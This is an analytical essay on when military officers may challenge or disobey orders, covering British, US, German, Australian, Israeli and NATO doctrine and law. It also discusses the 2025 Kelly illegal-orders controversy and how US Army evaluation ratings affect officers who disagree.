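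The ministry described the handbook as a complement to military doctrine, not as doctrine itself. Five years later the Army put the challenge guide into a doctrine note, replacing "reasonable" with "constructive". The guide still reads like advice for an office. It recommends evidence from think tanks and universities and mentions email as a good way to raise a concern. If the superior rejects the challenge, the guide reserves whistleblowing for failures of "regularity or propriety", terms British officials use about the proper handling of public money. An engineer on a brigade staff can follow most of this advice, but a captain under fire at a river can't.

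The evidence behind the guide also comes from a different level. Chilcot investigated ministers, senior officials and generals who had months to plan a war. Their groupthink is a good reason to want more challenge, but it doesn't show whether a page of advice produces any or would suit a battalion. In *Virtuous Decision-Making in War*, a short article for the defence institute RUSI, Roberts wrote that the handbook "merely scratches the surface" of Britain's poor record in joint political and military decisions. The National Security Adviser, reporting on the government's wider response, described an effort to change systems, capabilities and cultures across departments, which is a much larger task than publishing a guide.

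### Paragraph 47 and the law

The phrase "intelligent disobedience" comes from Ira Chaleff, an American writer on followership who has spoken at the Centre for Army Leadership. His model is the guide dog. Clark's *The Intelligently Disobedient Soldier* retells his example of a dog that refuses a blind owner's instruction to cross the road because it sees a car coming. The dog has been trained to do this, and the owner is glad of it and would have given a different instruction if they had been able to see the car.

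Paragraph 47 of the Followership Note brings this idea into British doctrine. It gives followers "reasonable freedoms to contravene a direct order or instruction" when they have new information, or face a moral dilemma, of which the leader is "unaware or unable to be informed". Because the leader need only be unaware, this covers a captain with a working radio whose colonel hasn't heard about the bridge yet. The U.S. Army would tell that captain to call first if there is time. The British text would be safer as "unaware and unable to be informed", and it is hard to believe the current wording was meant to excuse a captain from making a call that takes a minute.

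The paragraph then extends the idea to orders that a follower judges immoral, unethical or unlawful, which the follower has an obligation "to challenge". This is an odd verb for a paragraph about disobedience, because an officer must do more than challenge an unlawful order if the superior insists on it. The Note goes further in its passage on loyalty, where it says that if a leader's direction seems immoral, unlawful or unjust, the follower's loyalty to the organisation and to their own beliefs must prevail. "Unjust" could cover a great deal. For example, a captain may think it unjust that the same company has to lead the assault for the third time in a week.

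*When the world's at stake*, an article on the American site War on the Rocks, suggests a clearer way to divide the subject. It treats orders that would harm the mission, orders that are immoral but perhaps legal, and orders that threaten the political order as separate questions, because an officer's judgment is worth more in some of these areas than in others. Paragraph 47 combines the first two. In the guide-dog case, the colonel would probably agree with the captain if the colonel knew the facts, but when the captain objects on moral grounds, the colonel may know all the facts and still insist.

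In its most difficult sentence on the subject, the Army says that the leader must be able to trust a follower to serve the overall intent "even when this may contravene a lawful order". It distinguishes this from "simply wilful disobedience", which would be a serious offence. The Army therefore approves of some deliberate departures from lawful orders and condemns others, apparently depending on the follower's reasons.

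The offence makes no such distinction. Section 12 of the Armed Forces Act 2006 makes it an offence for someone subject to service law to disobey a lawful command if they intend to disobey or are reckless about whether they do. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. The section doesn't mention motive, so on a plain reading, a captain who knowingly leaves the ordered route to serve the colonel's purpose has still intended to disobey.

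In many realistic cases the captain would be legally safe anyway. According to the Manual of Service Law, as quoted in a court judgment published by The National Archives, a command is lawful only if, among other things, it is possible to carry out. Nobody can cross a collapsed bridge, so a captain who uses the ford instead has probably not disobeyed a lawful command. The captain might also argue that the order, read together with its intent, really meant "get across in time". The official notes to the *Armed Forces Act 2006* give this some support. They say that a person who negligently fails to consider what an order really meant hasn't committed this offence, which at least implies that an order's real meaning can differ from its apparent one.

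The case is harder when the bridge is still standing. The captain has a clear order to cross it, can't reach the colonel, and sees that the enemy has left the ford unguarded. Crossing the bridge would be possible and lawful, but the ford would serve the colonel's intent better. Paragraph 47 seems to support a captain who takes the ford, but section 12 seems to apply to the same captain. A doctrine note can't amend an Act of Parliament, so paragraph 47 is best read as a statement of how the Army hopes commanders will treat the captain, who depends on the colonel to act that way. The Army comes close to admitting this when it says that intelligent disobedience requires "the highest degree of trust".

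### Two stories about disobedience

British writers have illustrated the idea with history, but their two main examples don't fit paragraph 47 very well.

Clark's example is a German sergeant, Walther Rubarth, who crossed the River Meuse near Sedan on 13 May 1940 with an eleven-man team. Rubarth had reached his objective and had orders to stop and wait for reinforcements. An infantry officer arrived and told the team to set up a defensive position. Rubarth replied that the neighbouring division had stalled on the riverbank, and that his team was well placed to get behind the French defenders holding it there. After about a minute of argument the officer agreed, and the attack helped break the French line. Rubarth was brave and right, but the episode is a very good example of constructive challenge because he persuaded the officer and didn't have to defy him.

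The other example, which involves real defiance, is Major General Robert Ross's march on Washington in August 1814. Ross led a British force that had landed near the city. Lord Bathurst, the minister in London, wanted to draw American troops away from Canada and had told Ross not to attempt any extended operation far from the coast. Ross decided to march on the capital and sent word to the expedition's commander, Vice Admiral Cochrane, who refused permission and ordered him back to the fleet. Ross went ahead, defeated a force of about 8,000, and burned Washington's public buildings but spared private homes. Lash argues in *Mission Command and Intelligent Disobedience* that Ross was serving Bathurst's wider intent and showed restraint as well as initiative.

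That may be right, but Cochrane was within reach, and he had clearly said no when Ross told him the plan. In the terms of the Army's guide, Ross had made a challenge, lost it and gone ahead anyway. Ross's better defence is that Bathurst had given him command of the troops once they were ashore, so Cochrane may have had no authority to recall them. The dispute would then be about who was in charge. Lash thinks a modern commander would have no doubt about whose intent to follow, so this defence would not be available to anyone who copied Ross today.

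Both stories also end in success, and Clark concedes that negative examples from the German campaign were rarely recorded. Like General Milley's "disciplined disobedience", the stories have the weakness of favouring the officer whose gamble works.

Clark has other reasons to be cautious about copying the Germans. Their army spent the years between the wars teaching soldiers to think critically and question orders. Its 1933 field manual, like the U.S. Army's 1941 regulations, treated inaction as worse than a mistaken choice. Even so, Clark suspects that intelligent disobedience fully took hold only in elite formations, and asks whether it could take hold in the British Army. When The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, shared Clark's article, it asked readers where the line falls between having the moral courage to voice concerns and being insubordinate.

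Mac Gillavry, Stříbrný and Macháč, of the University of Defence in the Czech Republic, argued in July 2026 that battlefield conditions and the make-up of a force determine how far such disobedience can work. Poor communications or an enemy with far more soldiers can hinder it. They add that even in ideal circumstances it may fail in an army that doesn't separate responsibility from blame. The captain at the intact bridge needs that separation if the crossing at the ford goes badly, but paragraph 47 doesn't say how a commander should judge the choice.

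### Criticism and missing doctrine

Phil Mitten, a senior editor at Wavell Room, published the most direct criticism of the Note there in September 2023. In *Army Followership*, Mitten complained that the Note's first seven paragraphs keep changing what followership is, from an act to a relationship, a role and a partnership, and back again. Mitten also thought the Army was too concerned with how people follow those above them. In Mitten's view, a leader who accepts a subordinate's advice is following that subordinate, and doctrine should state this openly instead of leaving it to the leader's choice.

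The complaint about definitions is fair, though it matters little to an engineer with an objection. The larger complaint is partly mistaken, because the Army does say that superiors will sometimes need to follow people junior to them. But Mitten is right that much depends on the leader's goodwill. The guide tells the colonel what a good superior should do, but if the colonel does otherwise, the only remedy it provides is a whistleblowing route that wouldn't cover a bad plan. Mitten did not discuss paragraph 47. The Army does not seem to have replied publicly, and there seems to be no detailed public critique of that paragraph, so the riskiest part of the Note has had very little open debate.

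A planned doctrine note on mission command might have cleared this up, but it doesn't appear to have come out. In November 2024 the Centre for Army Leadership planned to publish it the following spring, according to the programme for its *Leadership and Mission Command Conference* (2024). In August 2026 the centre's *CAL Conference details* page still listed the note as due in 2025, and the note was missing from the centre's *Army leadership publications*. The Army may have an internal version. The centre had also moved on to a new subject, leadership and artificial intelligence, for its *CAL Annual Conference 2025* (2025).

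The missing note is easy to confuse with two similar publications. The Centre for Army Leadership's *Mission Command and Leadership on Operations Since 1991* (2024) is a book of recollections by people who served on operations from the Gulf War onwards. The Ministry of Defence's *Developing Command and Control* (2025) is a concept paper for all the services.

The British Army's 2021 *Army Leadership Doctrine* still seems to be in force. The centre listed it in August 2026, and Canham was working from it in mid-2025. Sharp said the Army had deliberately made it broad so that it wouldn't need frequent revision. Its passage on mission command says that leaders owe their subordinates direction, resources and limits, and that subordinates owe loyalty and discipline in return. The Followership Note, which the Army numbered as a companion to the doctrine, adds the important explanation that this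 loyalty can include an objection.

The Note makes a small mistake of its own by citing an outdated source for the "responsibility to act" that it treats as central to mission command. The British Army had withdrawn that source, the 2017 edition of *Army Doctrine Publication Land Operations*, in May 2022. The 2022 edition, which Lash quotes, kept mission command.

### Germany, Australia, Israel and NATO

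The modern German armed forces address challenge to superiors through *Innere Führung* ("inner leadership"), a set of principles for leadership and civic education. West Germany adopted it in the 1950s to break with the army that had served Hitler. Its central idea is the "citizen in uniform", who keeps a citizen's rights and conscience while serving. The British Note quotes the 2017 edition of the German regulation, which calls trust "the key attribute of responsible leadership". German soldiers can also write directly to a parliamentary commissioner without going through their superiors, and German law limits which orders they must obey.

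Clark's example calls for caution because Rubarth's army, which gave sergeants great freedom in how they fought, also carried out criminal orders on a huge scale. An army that is very good at departing from orders to help the mission can still be terrible at refusing them on moral grounds. Clark recognises the danger, noting that too much deference has led even non-politicised troops to carry out genocide. This danger is another reason for the British Army to separate the two kinds of disobedience that paragraph 47 combines. The emphasis on conscience doesn't settle the everyday case of a German major who thinks the bridge plan is poor but has no moral objection to it. Nor does a general commitment to trust establish when the major should speak or stop objecting.

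Australia's joint publication on command, ADF-P-0, treats mission command as a spectrum. It runs from what Australians call guided command, which gives subordinates wide freedom over the method, to detailed command, in which the superior prescribes much more. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre argues that every part of the spectrum suits some situations. For example, after a subordinate has mismanaged an assault on a strongpoint, the commander would be justified in giving detailed guidance for the next action, to make sure it succeeds and to teach the subordinate a better way.

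The Australian spectrum measures how much freedom a subordinate has to act, whereas the British one measures how strongly a subordinate disagrees. A captain under detailed command has less freedom to change the plan alone, and so has more need to object while the colonel is still making it. But the colonel is least likely to take objections seriously from a captain who has just botched an assault. The commander should keep listening while tightening control, because the captain's earlier failure doesn't mean the current objection is wrong.

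Israeli military intelligence takes a different approach. After the surprise attack of October 1973, it set up a small office to argue against the prevailing assessment. Its staff don't have to find the courage to object, because objecting is their job, but colleagues can discount their objections for the same reason. The office covers intelligence assessments, so a company commander who doubts a plan of attack still has to rely on the ordinary norms of command.

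NATO has adopted mission command in its joint doctrine, but the officers in its headquarters have learned different rules about disagreement. A Marine on a multinational staff may stop arguing as soon as the commander states a decision, while a British officer may still expect to hear the reasons. A commander could avoid some confusion by telling the staff at the start when objections are welcome and how they will be handled.

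A dash in the table below means that the texts and practices described here don't settle the point, though the force may still have a rule on it.

| Force | Who should speak | When | What the superior owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Army | Any professional, with most of the stress on the commander's invitation | During planning; once an order no longer fits, call first if there is time | A climate free of reproach |
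| U.S. Marine Corps | Every subordinate, as a duty | Until the commander states a decision | Encouragement of candor, and no hiding behind rank |
| British Army | Every follower, as a duty | Early enough to change course, until the superior has considered reasonable challenge and decided | A full hearing, reasons for a refusal, and no side-lining afterwards |
| Germany | The soldier as a citizen with a conscience | — | Trust |
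| Australia | — | — | Control that fits the situation |
| Israel (military intelligence) | An office with the job of arguing the opposite case | While analysts are forming an assessment | — |
| NATO | — | — | A clear intent and freedom over the method |

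## When must objection stop and obedience begin?

An officer normally argues until the superior decides, and then complies, which is also the Marine Corps rule. *Dissent and Strategic Leadership of the Military Professions* (Snider, 2008) quotes the historian Richard Kohn, who says the military's job is to "advise and then execute lawful orders". Compliance matters because a brigade can't cross a river while its battalions are still debating where, and because the officer who lost the debate may have been wrong.

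Kohn's word "lawful" allows an exception for unlawful orders, and nobody in the debate disputes it. American officers and scholars have argued for decades about whether there is another exception, for lawful orders that seem likely to do great harm.

### What counts as disobedience

The American forces are subject to the Uniform Code of Military Justice, a criminal code enacted by Congress. Article 90 makes it a crime to wilfully disobey a lawful command from a superior commissioned officer. The maximum sentence in peacetime is five years' confinement and a dishonourable discharge, and in time of war a court-martial can impose death. Article 92 is broader. It includes general regulations and lawful orders from other people with authority to give them, and the failure to obey doesn't have to be wilful. A captain who knew about an order and carelessly failed to carry it out could be guilty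 under Article 92 but not under Article 90. Section 12 of the British Armed Forces Act is closer to Article 90, since it requires intention or recklessness.

The Manual for Courts-Martial, which contains the president's rules for applying the American code, partly answers when obedience must begin. An order has to be a specific instruction to do or not do something, so a colonel's approving remark about the bridge plan is not an order. Once the colonel gives an order, the recipient must comply immediately unless the order allows for delay. If the order is to be carried out later, announcing an intention to disobey is not yet disobedience, though it may be the separate offence of disrespect.

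So an engineer who learns on Tuesday that the bridge approaches must be ready by dawn on Wednesday can legally spend part of Tuesday evening asking the colonel to reconsider. If the colonel radios a captain to cross now, the captain has no time to do that. Neither officer commits an offence by complying while still disagreeing. The Marine Corps asks for more than compliance, telling officers to support a decision as though it were their own.

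Under section 11 of Germany's Soldiers' Act, a soldier must carry out orders completely, conscientiously and promptly, but it isn't disobedience to ignore an order that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose. A soldier must not carry out an order if doing so would be a crime, but one who does is guilty only if they recognised the crime or if it was obvious from the circumstances they knew about. A soldier who disobeys because they wrongly believe an order violates human dignity is excused only if the mistake was unavoidable and they could not reasonably have been expected to use legal remedies instead.

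German courts have also given weight to conscience. In 2005 the Federal Administrative Court relied on the constitutional freedom of conscience to clear Major Florian Pfaff, who had refused to keep working on a military software project because he feared it would support the war in Iraq. An American major would probably have lost, because under the Manual for Courts-Martial, conscience, religion and personal philosophy do not excuse disobeying an otherwise lawful order.

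### Unlawful orders and bad ones

American courts presume that an order is lawful, and a subordinate who disobeys takes the risk of being wrong. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, points out that the presumption does not cover a "patently illegal order", such as an order to commit a crime.

The best-known American case is that of Lieutenant William Calley, whose platoon killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians at My Lai in 1968. According to an account on War on the Rocks, Calley testified that his company commander, Captain Ernest Medina, had told him to "waste them", which Medina denied. A court-martial convicted Calley of murdering 22 people. Under the present rule, obeying orders is no defence if the accused knew the order was unlawful, or if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known.

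A merely unwise order, like the one to rebuild the bridge under fire, is still binding. In a post about the law of obedience, American Constitution Society (2018) considers what happens if a president orders something "deeply unwise". The duty to refuse covers manifestly illegal orders, so a general who just thinks the president is making a terrible mistake can't rely on it.

In difficult cases, the officer can't tell whether an order is lawful. Suppose the colonel orders artillery fire on a farm beside the ford, and the captain saw a family there yesterday. The attack would be unlawful if the expected harm to civilians were excessive compared with the military advantage. But the colonel may have an hour-old photograph showing that the family has left and a machine gun is now there. After the Second World War, an American tribunal trying senior German commanders in the High Command Case held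 that an officer may generally presume that superiors have checked an order's legality, and is not criminally responsible for "a mere error in judgment as to disputable legal questions". War on the Rocks' *Guardians or Guardrails?* notes that the Pentagon's Law of War Manual treats this passage as its guiding principle.

The law therefore makes obeying a doubtful order much safer than refusing it. An officer who obeys has a defence if the order turns out to be unlawful but wasn't obviously so, while one who refuses has no matching defence if it turns out to be lawful, however reasonable the doubt was. Either choice can still lead to punishment, as the Orders Project's *Sourcebook* (2025), written for a group that puts service members in touch with lawyers, warns. Ghiotto (2025), a law professor, thinks this imbalance has serious consequences for presidential orders, because once government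 lawyers have supplied a justification, officers have only a vague and very legalistic test to set against it, and a lot to lose if they apply it wrongly.

The captain's best option is to say what he or she knows. Asking "I saw a family there yesterday. Are they gone?" takes a few seconds and isn't disobedience. It may produce the photograph. If it doesn't, the colonel can no longer claim not to have known about the family, and the captain has better grounds for asking a military lawyer or, if the facts are clear enough, for refusing.

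US Army leadership doctrine makes it harder to tell when objection must stop. Dan Maurer, a former Army lawyer, quotes its statement that soldiers "reject and report illegal, unethical, or immoral orders" in a passage reproduced in *Another must read from Dan Maurer* (2024). Of those three adjectives, only "illegal" matches the criminal code. A captain who rejected a lawful order as unethical would be doing what the doctrine describes, but would probably be guilty under Article 90. Paragraph 47 of the British Army's Followership Note creates the same problem, and in both countries the statute overrides the doctrine.

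### Official channels for dissent

The strongest formal right to disagree belongs to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who are the heads of the US military services and a few other top officers. Their chairman is the president's principal military adviser. Under section 151 of Title 10 of the US Code, any other member who disagrees with the chairman's advice may submit a different opinion, which the chairman must present to the president or the defense secretary alongside the chairman's own. Members may also make recommendations to Congress on their own initiative, provided they tell the defense secretary first.

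On any staff, a chief of staff who disagrees with the engineer can leave the engineer's view out of the briefing, and the colonel will never know that anyone had doubts. Section 151 doesn't allow the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to do that to the head of the Navy. A brigade engineer has no equivalent right, though a colonel could easily create one by asking for dissenting views on the same page as the staff's recommendation. Even the Joint Chiefs have only a right to be heard, and section 151 doesn't permit them to delay anything after the president decides.

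Other Americans in uniform can go to an inspector general, an official who investigates complaints of wrongdoing and mismanagement. Section 1034 of Title 10 bars anyone from stopping a service member's lawful communications with an inspector general or a member of Congress, and bans reprisals for them. It also protects reports to commanders, but only on certain subjects, including lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority and specific dangers to public health or safety. The statute would cover the engineer's report that someone falsified the bridge's load test, but almost certainly not the engineer's advice to the colonel that the ford is a better crossing. The engineer could write to Congress about the ford, as long as the letter disclosed no secrets, but a reply would come too late to affect the crossing.

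British soldiers have less legal protection. The 1998 whistleblowing law that covers most British employees excludes the armed forces, so soldiers depend on the Ministry of Defence's own policy. In the guide to constructive challenge, whistleblowing is for failures of regularity or propriety. Soldiers can also make a separate service complaint if they think they have been wronged. An engineer whom the colonel sidelined for objecting could complain about the sidelining, but couldn't use the complaint to reopen the choice of crossing.

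Germany's complaints code states most plainly how a soldier can both object and obey. A soldier may complain about an order but must still carry it out in the meantime, unless section 11 releases them from it. They must also wait overnight before filing, which gives them time to calm down.

### Huntington and Burk on obedience

None of these channels lets an officer refuse a lawful order because it would do harm. The modern American argument about whether professional ethics nonetheless ever demands such a refusal starts with the political scientist Samuel Huntington. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), he wrote that a military man who receives a legal order from an authorised superior "does not hesitate" and "obeys instantly".

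Huntington was less absolute than those words suggest. He accepted that a soldier remains a moral being, and that conscience could justify disobedience in rare and extreme cases. But he thought officers should nearly always obey, because rank usually reflects greater knowledge and ability, and because political judgments lie outside an officer's competence. In *What Discord Follows*, Cohn, Margulies and Robinson (2019) retell Huntington's story of a German officer who thought his government was wrong, felt bound to obey it, and escaped the dilemma by walking into Polish machine-gun fire. They add that Huntington seems to have embellished the story.

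His reasoning is strongest where a general disagrees with an elected government about policy, because voters can remove a president for a bad decision about going to war, but they can't remove a general for one. It is weaker in the river example, since mission command exists because the colonel often knows less about the bridge than the captain does. But that supports the captain only when the facts have changed, because a captain who knows nothing that the colonel doesn't know has no better claim to be right.

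The sociologist James Burk took a middle position in *Responsible Obedience by Military Professionals* (2009). His central point is that people can be responsible for their actions only if they have some freedom to choose them. An army that wants to hold Calley responsible for My Lai must therefore treat its officers as moral agents and can't demand blind obedience from them. Burk accepted the awkward consequence that officers with discretion will sometimes misuse it, and subtitled the essay "The Discretion to Do What Is Wrong".

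This explains why "I was only following orders" is a poor excuse, and why a staff officer can't hand responsibility for bad advice to the colonel who accepted it. But showing that officers need some discretion doesn't show that it extends to refusing lawful orders, because a person can be fully responsible for a decision to obey.

### Milburn's duty to disobey

Andrew Milburn, then a lieutenant colonel in the Marines, argued in *Breaking Ranks* (2010) that an officer has a duty to disobey an immoral order even when it is legal. He considered an order immoral if it was likely to harm the nation, the military or subordinates and its benefits didn't clearly outweigh that harm. He thought this duty applied to policy as well as tactics, and that it made officers a useful check on politicians.

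Milburn rests much of his case on the oath. American officers swear to support and defend the Constitution but, unlike enlisted soldiers, do not promise to obey the orders of the officers above them. He notes that none of the services lists obedience among its core values. He also thought that Congress had neglected its duty to oversee the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and that this left only officers in a position to stop some disasters in time. One of his examples is the American decision in May 2003 to disband Iraq's security forces, which put thousands of armed and angry young men out of work. He suggested that commanders would have been justified in refusing to carry it out if the results were predictable.

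Milburn surveyed 20 senior officers at the Marine Corps War College, and all of them could imagine disobeying a lawful order. Their reasons ranged from being unable to live with themselves to expecting the mission to fail. Twenty officers at one college are too few to represent the profession, and imagining disobedience is much easier than actually disobeying. Still, the survey suggests that these officers did not think their job required the instant obedience Huntington described.

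Paul Yingling, an Army officer whom Milburn had cited approvingly on the failings of Congress, replied within weeks in *Breaking Ranks?* (Yingling, 2010). He objected that Milburn's position would let an officer's private judgment override what voters had decided through their laws and elected leaders. Cohn and colleagues made a practical version of this objection. Officers will disagree about whether a war is in the national interest or whether Congress has supervised it properly, and somebody has to settle the matter, but officers would be governing if they settled it themselves.

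The oath to support the Constitution does not seem to give generals authority over the civilians who give them orders. Swain and Pierce (2017), in *The Commission and the Oath*, note that Article VI requires the same oath of support from "all executive and judicial Officers". Those civilians have therefore sworn to support the same Constitution, and it puts them in charge.

Milburn's definition causes even more trouble, because it counts unwise orders as immoral. Nearly every bad military plan is likely to harm subordinates without enough benefit. The engineer who expects the bridge repair to waste lives would therefore have a duty to refuse, and so would any company commander who thought the risk was too high.

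One of Milburn's examples shows the danger. In 2010, the year before the American military stopped excluding openly gay people, Milburn asked readers to imagine that the government had ended the policy and that a service chief dragged his feet. He condemned this, partly because the chief might be wrong about the effects. But by Milburn's definition, a chief who sincerely believed that the change would damage the service would have a duty to disobey openly. Disobeying openly would not make the chief's forecast any more reliable.

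Milburn's argument is stronger on how to disobey. A third of the surveyed officers preferred indirect methods, such as leaking to journalists or carrying out an order as slowly as possible, which American officers call slow-rolling. One Army colonel described slow-rolling as the most common form of disobedience he had seen. Milburn rejected it as deceptive. It is also the opposite of candor, because the commander believes the order is being carried out and plans accordingly. An open refusal at least lets the commander reconsider or find someone else to do the job. Milburn thought his position left civilian control intact because leaders could still fire an officer who openly refused. That is a fair answer in peacetime, but in a crisis a refusal could determine the outcome before a replacement arrived.

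His argument looks better in a case he raised later. In 2019 there was an outcry over a White House request to keep a warship named after the McCain family out of President Trump's sight during a visit to Japan. Milburn wrote in War on the Rocks that he was most disturbed that someone in uniform had complied. An officer who objected to that request could rely on the settled professional rule that the armed forces stay out of party politics, and other officers could judge whether the request broke it. The officer wouldn't need to predict the course of a war. Even so, it would make sense to object and ask for the order in writing before refusing.

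In The Strategy Bridge's *Professional Disobedience*, the philosopher Pauline Shanks Kaurin distinguishes obedience, which is owed within a hierarchy and backed by punishment, from loyalty, which rests on trust and can be owed to several parties. Loyalty can therefore sometimes require disobedience. This helps explain why a refusal can be honourable, but an officer still has to work out which loyalty comes first.

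### Resigning in protest

Resigning would let an officer avoid both carrying out the order and defying it, but Kohn and General Richard Myers, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote in 2007 that the United States has no tradition of such resignations, "and for good reason". They worry that if generals can threaten to resign whenever they dislike a policy, a president will have to bargain with them, and that several resignations at once could defeat a policy that voters had chosen.

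Milburn replied that generals like their jobs and would choose their causes carefully. He worried more about quiet departures. Lieutenant General Gregory Newbold left the Marines four months before the invasion of Iraq, partly because he opposed it. He said nothing in public until April 2006, three years into the war, when he wrote in *Time* that he regretted not challenging its supporters more openly. Five other retired generals also spoke out that year, in what the press called the Revolt of the Generals. Milburn concluded that a resignation should be public and should come while it can still affect the decision.

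Snider, a retired colonel teaching at West Point, judged the 2006 protest by its effect on trust in the military. He proposed weighing how grave the issue is, whether it falls within the officer's expertise, what the officer gives up by speaking, when the officer speaks, and whether the dissent fits the rest of the officer's career. Newbold's case is mixed on these tests. The issue was as grave as any, but he lost most of his influence by waiting. Snider wanted the profession to keep discouraging public dissent but allow it on rare occasions. He kept this position in *Dissent, Resignation, and the Moral Agency of Senior Military Professionals* (2016), which defends loyal dissent by senior officers, including resignation.

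That seems about right for generals. An officer who resigns and explains why leaves the decision with the government, which can appoint a replacement immediately. Threatening to resign unless the policy changes is different, because it uses the office to pressure the government. The question hardly arises for junior officers. Many owe years of service, and an American officer's resignation takes effect only when the service accepts it, so the captain at the river can't resign on the spot.

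### The 2025 video on illegal orders

On 18 November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans of the armed forces or intelligence agencies, released a video for military personnel. Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, told them, "You can refuse illegal orders." The others were Senator Elissa Slotkin and Representatives Jason Crow, Chris Deluzio, Maggie Goodlander and Chrissy Houlahan. The Trump administration had been sending National Guard troops into American cities and attacking boats it accused of smuggling drugs, and Kelly had criticised both.

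President Trump called the video "SEDITIOUS BEHAVIOR, punishable by DEATH!" in a post quoted by California Insider. The FBI opened an inquiry. On 5 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth censured Kelly for undermining the chain of command and counselling disobedience to lawful orders. Hegseth also began proceedings that could reduce Kelly's retired rank and pay, and warned that Kelly could be prosecuted if he continued.

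Kelly's sentence was legally correct, and if anything too mild, since a soldier *must* refuse an order to commit an obvious crime. But it was of little practical use, because the lawmakers didn't name an order in the video, and a soldier who wonders whether a particular boat strike is legal still faces the presumption that it is. Hegseth complained that the message, together with Kelly's other statements, amounted to telling troops to refuse orders in operations that the government considered lawful.

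Kelly sued. In February a Washington grand jury refused to indict the six lawmakers, and two days later Judge Richard Leon blocked the Pentagon's measures pending a final judgment, as Stars and Stripes (2026) reported. In granting this preliminary injunction in *Kelly v. Hegseth* (2026), Leon, of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, found that Kelly was likely to succeed in showing a violation of his freedom of speech. He wrote that no court had ever applied the tighter limits on serving members' speech to retired ones, let alone to a retired officer who helps oversee the military in Congress.

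The government appealed. Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* reported that two of the three judges seemed to favour Kelly at the hearing on 7 May. It is unclear whether the appeals court has ruled since. The political quarrel has continued. In November 2026 the House of Representatives shelved a Republican-led attempt to impeach Hegseth that cited retaliation against Kelly (Murray, 2026, *Hegseth ouster stalls, but Kelly feud goes on*).

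A victory for Kelly would do little for officers still serving. The government's main precedent is the Supreme Court's 1974 decision against Captain Howard Levy, an Army doctor who disobeyed an order to train Special Forces medics and told Black soldiers that they should refuse to go to Vietnam. Reason (2026) reported that Judge Nina Pillard distinguished the two men at the hearing because Kelly had never urged anyone to disobey a lawful order. A serving captain can safely remind a platoon that it must refuse illegal orders. If the captain wrongly adds that the order to cross a river tomorrow is illegal, the case will look much more like Levy's.

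## How do evaluation and promotion reward or punish disagreement?

An engineer breaks no law by telling the colonel that the bridge plan will fail and then helping to carry it out. But the colonel writes the part of the engineer's annual report that matters most for promotion, and can give the top rating to fewer than half of the officers of each rank. If only four can receive it, an engineer who slightly annoys the colonel may drop from fourth place to fifth and lose it. This can happen without the colonel intending a punishment, and the engineer may never learn whether the objection was the reason.

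### How the US Army rates an officer

The Department of the Army's regulation *Evaluation Reporting System* (2025) sets the current rules. The February revision removed diversity policies and kept the limits on top ratings.

Suppose the engineer is a major. At the start of the rating year, the engineer discusses goals with the rater, normally the engineer's immediate boss. The senior rater, here the colonel, approves those goals. At the end of the year, the rater assesses how well the engineer did the job, and can mark fewer than half of the officers of a rank as "Excels". The colonel then judges the engineer's potential against all the majors the colonel has rated, past and present. The best box is "Most Qualified", which the Army intends for the upper third. "Highly Qualified" is for officers in line with the majority. *Evaluating Our Evaluations* (Evans and Robinson, 2020) reports that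 senior raters rarely use the two lower boxes. The colonel also writes a few lines about the engineer and suggests suitable jobs for the next three to five years.

Army headquarters keeps a running count of each senior rater's top ratings, called a profile, which follows the senior rater from job to job. "Most Qualified" ratings must stay below 50 percent of the total for each rank. If a colonel goes over the limit when rating a major, which the Army calls a misfire, headquarters changes the major's rating to "Highly Qualified" but still counts it as "Most Qualified" in the colonel's profile.

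GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, says the services' evaluation systems are meant both to help officers improve and to give promotion boards a record to judge them by. These purposes conflict when an officer has doubts, because the person meant to coach the officer through a disagreement is also forming impressions that will go into the officer's record.

### Nine majors and four top ratings

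A senior rater must keep "Most Qualified" ratings under half of the total, so a colonel with nine majors and no earlier ratings can give four. Headquarters counts reports in the order they arrive, and a new senior rater can give only one top rating in the first four. The colonel would therefore have to time the other three top-rated reports, for instance by sending them fifth, seventh and ninth. If the colonel gives only three top ratings this year, the next nine reports can include five, because eight out of eighteen is still under half.

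The Army encourages senior raters to hold some top-box ratings in reserve. Evans and Robinson quote its personnel command as saying that senior raters use the top box for 37 to 42 percent of officers on average. At that rate, a senior rater with nine majors would give three or four of them a top-box rating.

Because of the cap, some good officers miss a top rating even if the colonel is perfectly fair. If the Army assigned majors to brigades at random, about one in seven groups of nine would contain five or more who belonged in the Army's top third. Evans and Robinson did a similar calculation for groups of five and found that about 259 officers in every 5,000 would miss a deserved top rating each year, even if senior raters judged everyone correctly.

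Near the cut-off, a colonel often chooses between majors who are almost equally good. A small irritation can then decide who gets the higher rating, and the colonel may sincerely believe that it didn't. The other major gets "Highly Qualified", a respectable rating that needs no criticism to justify it. The Army has a procedure for challenging reports that are illegal or unjust, but an engineer whom the colonel ranked fifth out of nine has very little evidence to show an investigator.

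The regulation requires senior raters to comment on an officer if a completed investigation found that the officer retaliated against someone for reporting sexual harassment. The same list of duties does not require comment on a commander who retaliates against a staff officer for disagreeing about a plan.

### What a promotion board sees

*Simulation-based analysis and optimization of the United States Army performance appraisal system* (Evans, 2018) describes how a board of 17 generals considers majors for promotion to lieutenant colonel. The generals know little or nothing about the officers personally. Each officer's file contains a one-page career summary, evaluations, awards, transcripts and any reprimands. Each general scores every file from zero to six in half-point steps. The board then ranks the officers by total score and recommends as many as the Army has places for.

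Majors who are passed over for promotion twice generally have to leave. Under the pension system Evans describes, those who left before completing twenty years of service got no pension.

Boards read quickly. In Task & Purpose's *Army axes promotion boards that weighed opinions of peers, subordinates for commanders*, a former officer says that a senior rater's comments average 18 words and that a board choosing commanders generally looks at five reports. That is about 90 words in total. The board would learn that the engineer had once saved the colonel from a terrible plan only if the colonel used some of those words to say so.

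Evans obtained promotion rates from the Army's personnel command for two years when the Army was shrinking. Evans, Bae and Roy (2017) also found that these ratings were the best indicator of who got promoted.

| Top ratings in the file | Promoted to lieutenant colonel, 2015 | Promoted, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 17.3% | 12.7% |
| 3 | 73.7% | 80.3% |
| 4 | 96.9% | 98.4% |
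| 5 | 98.2% | 100.0% |

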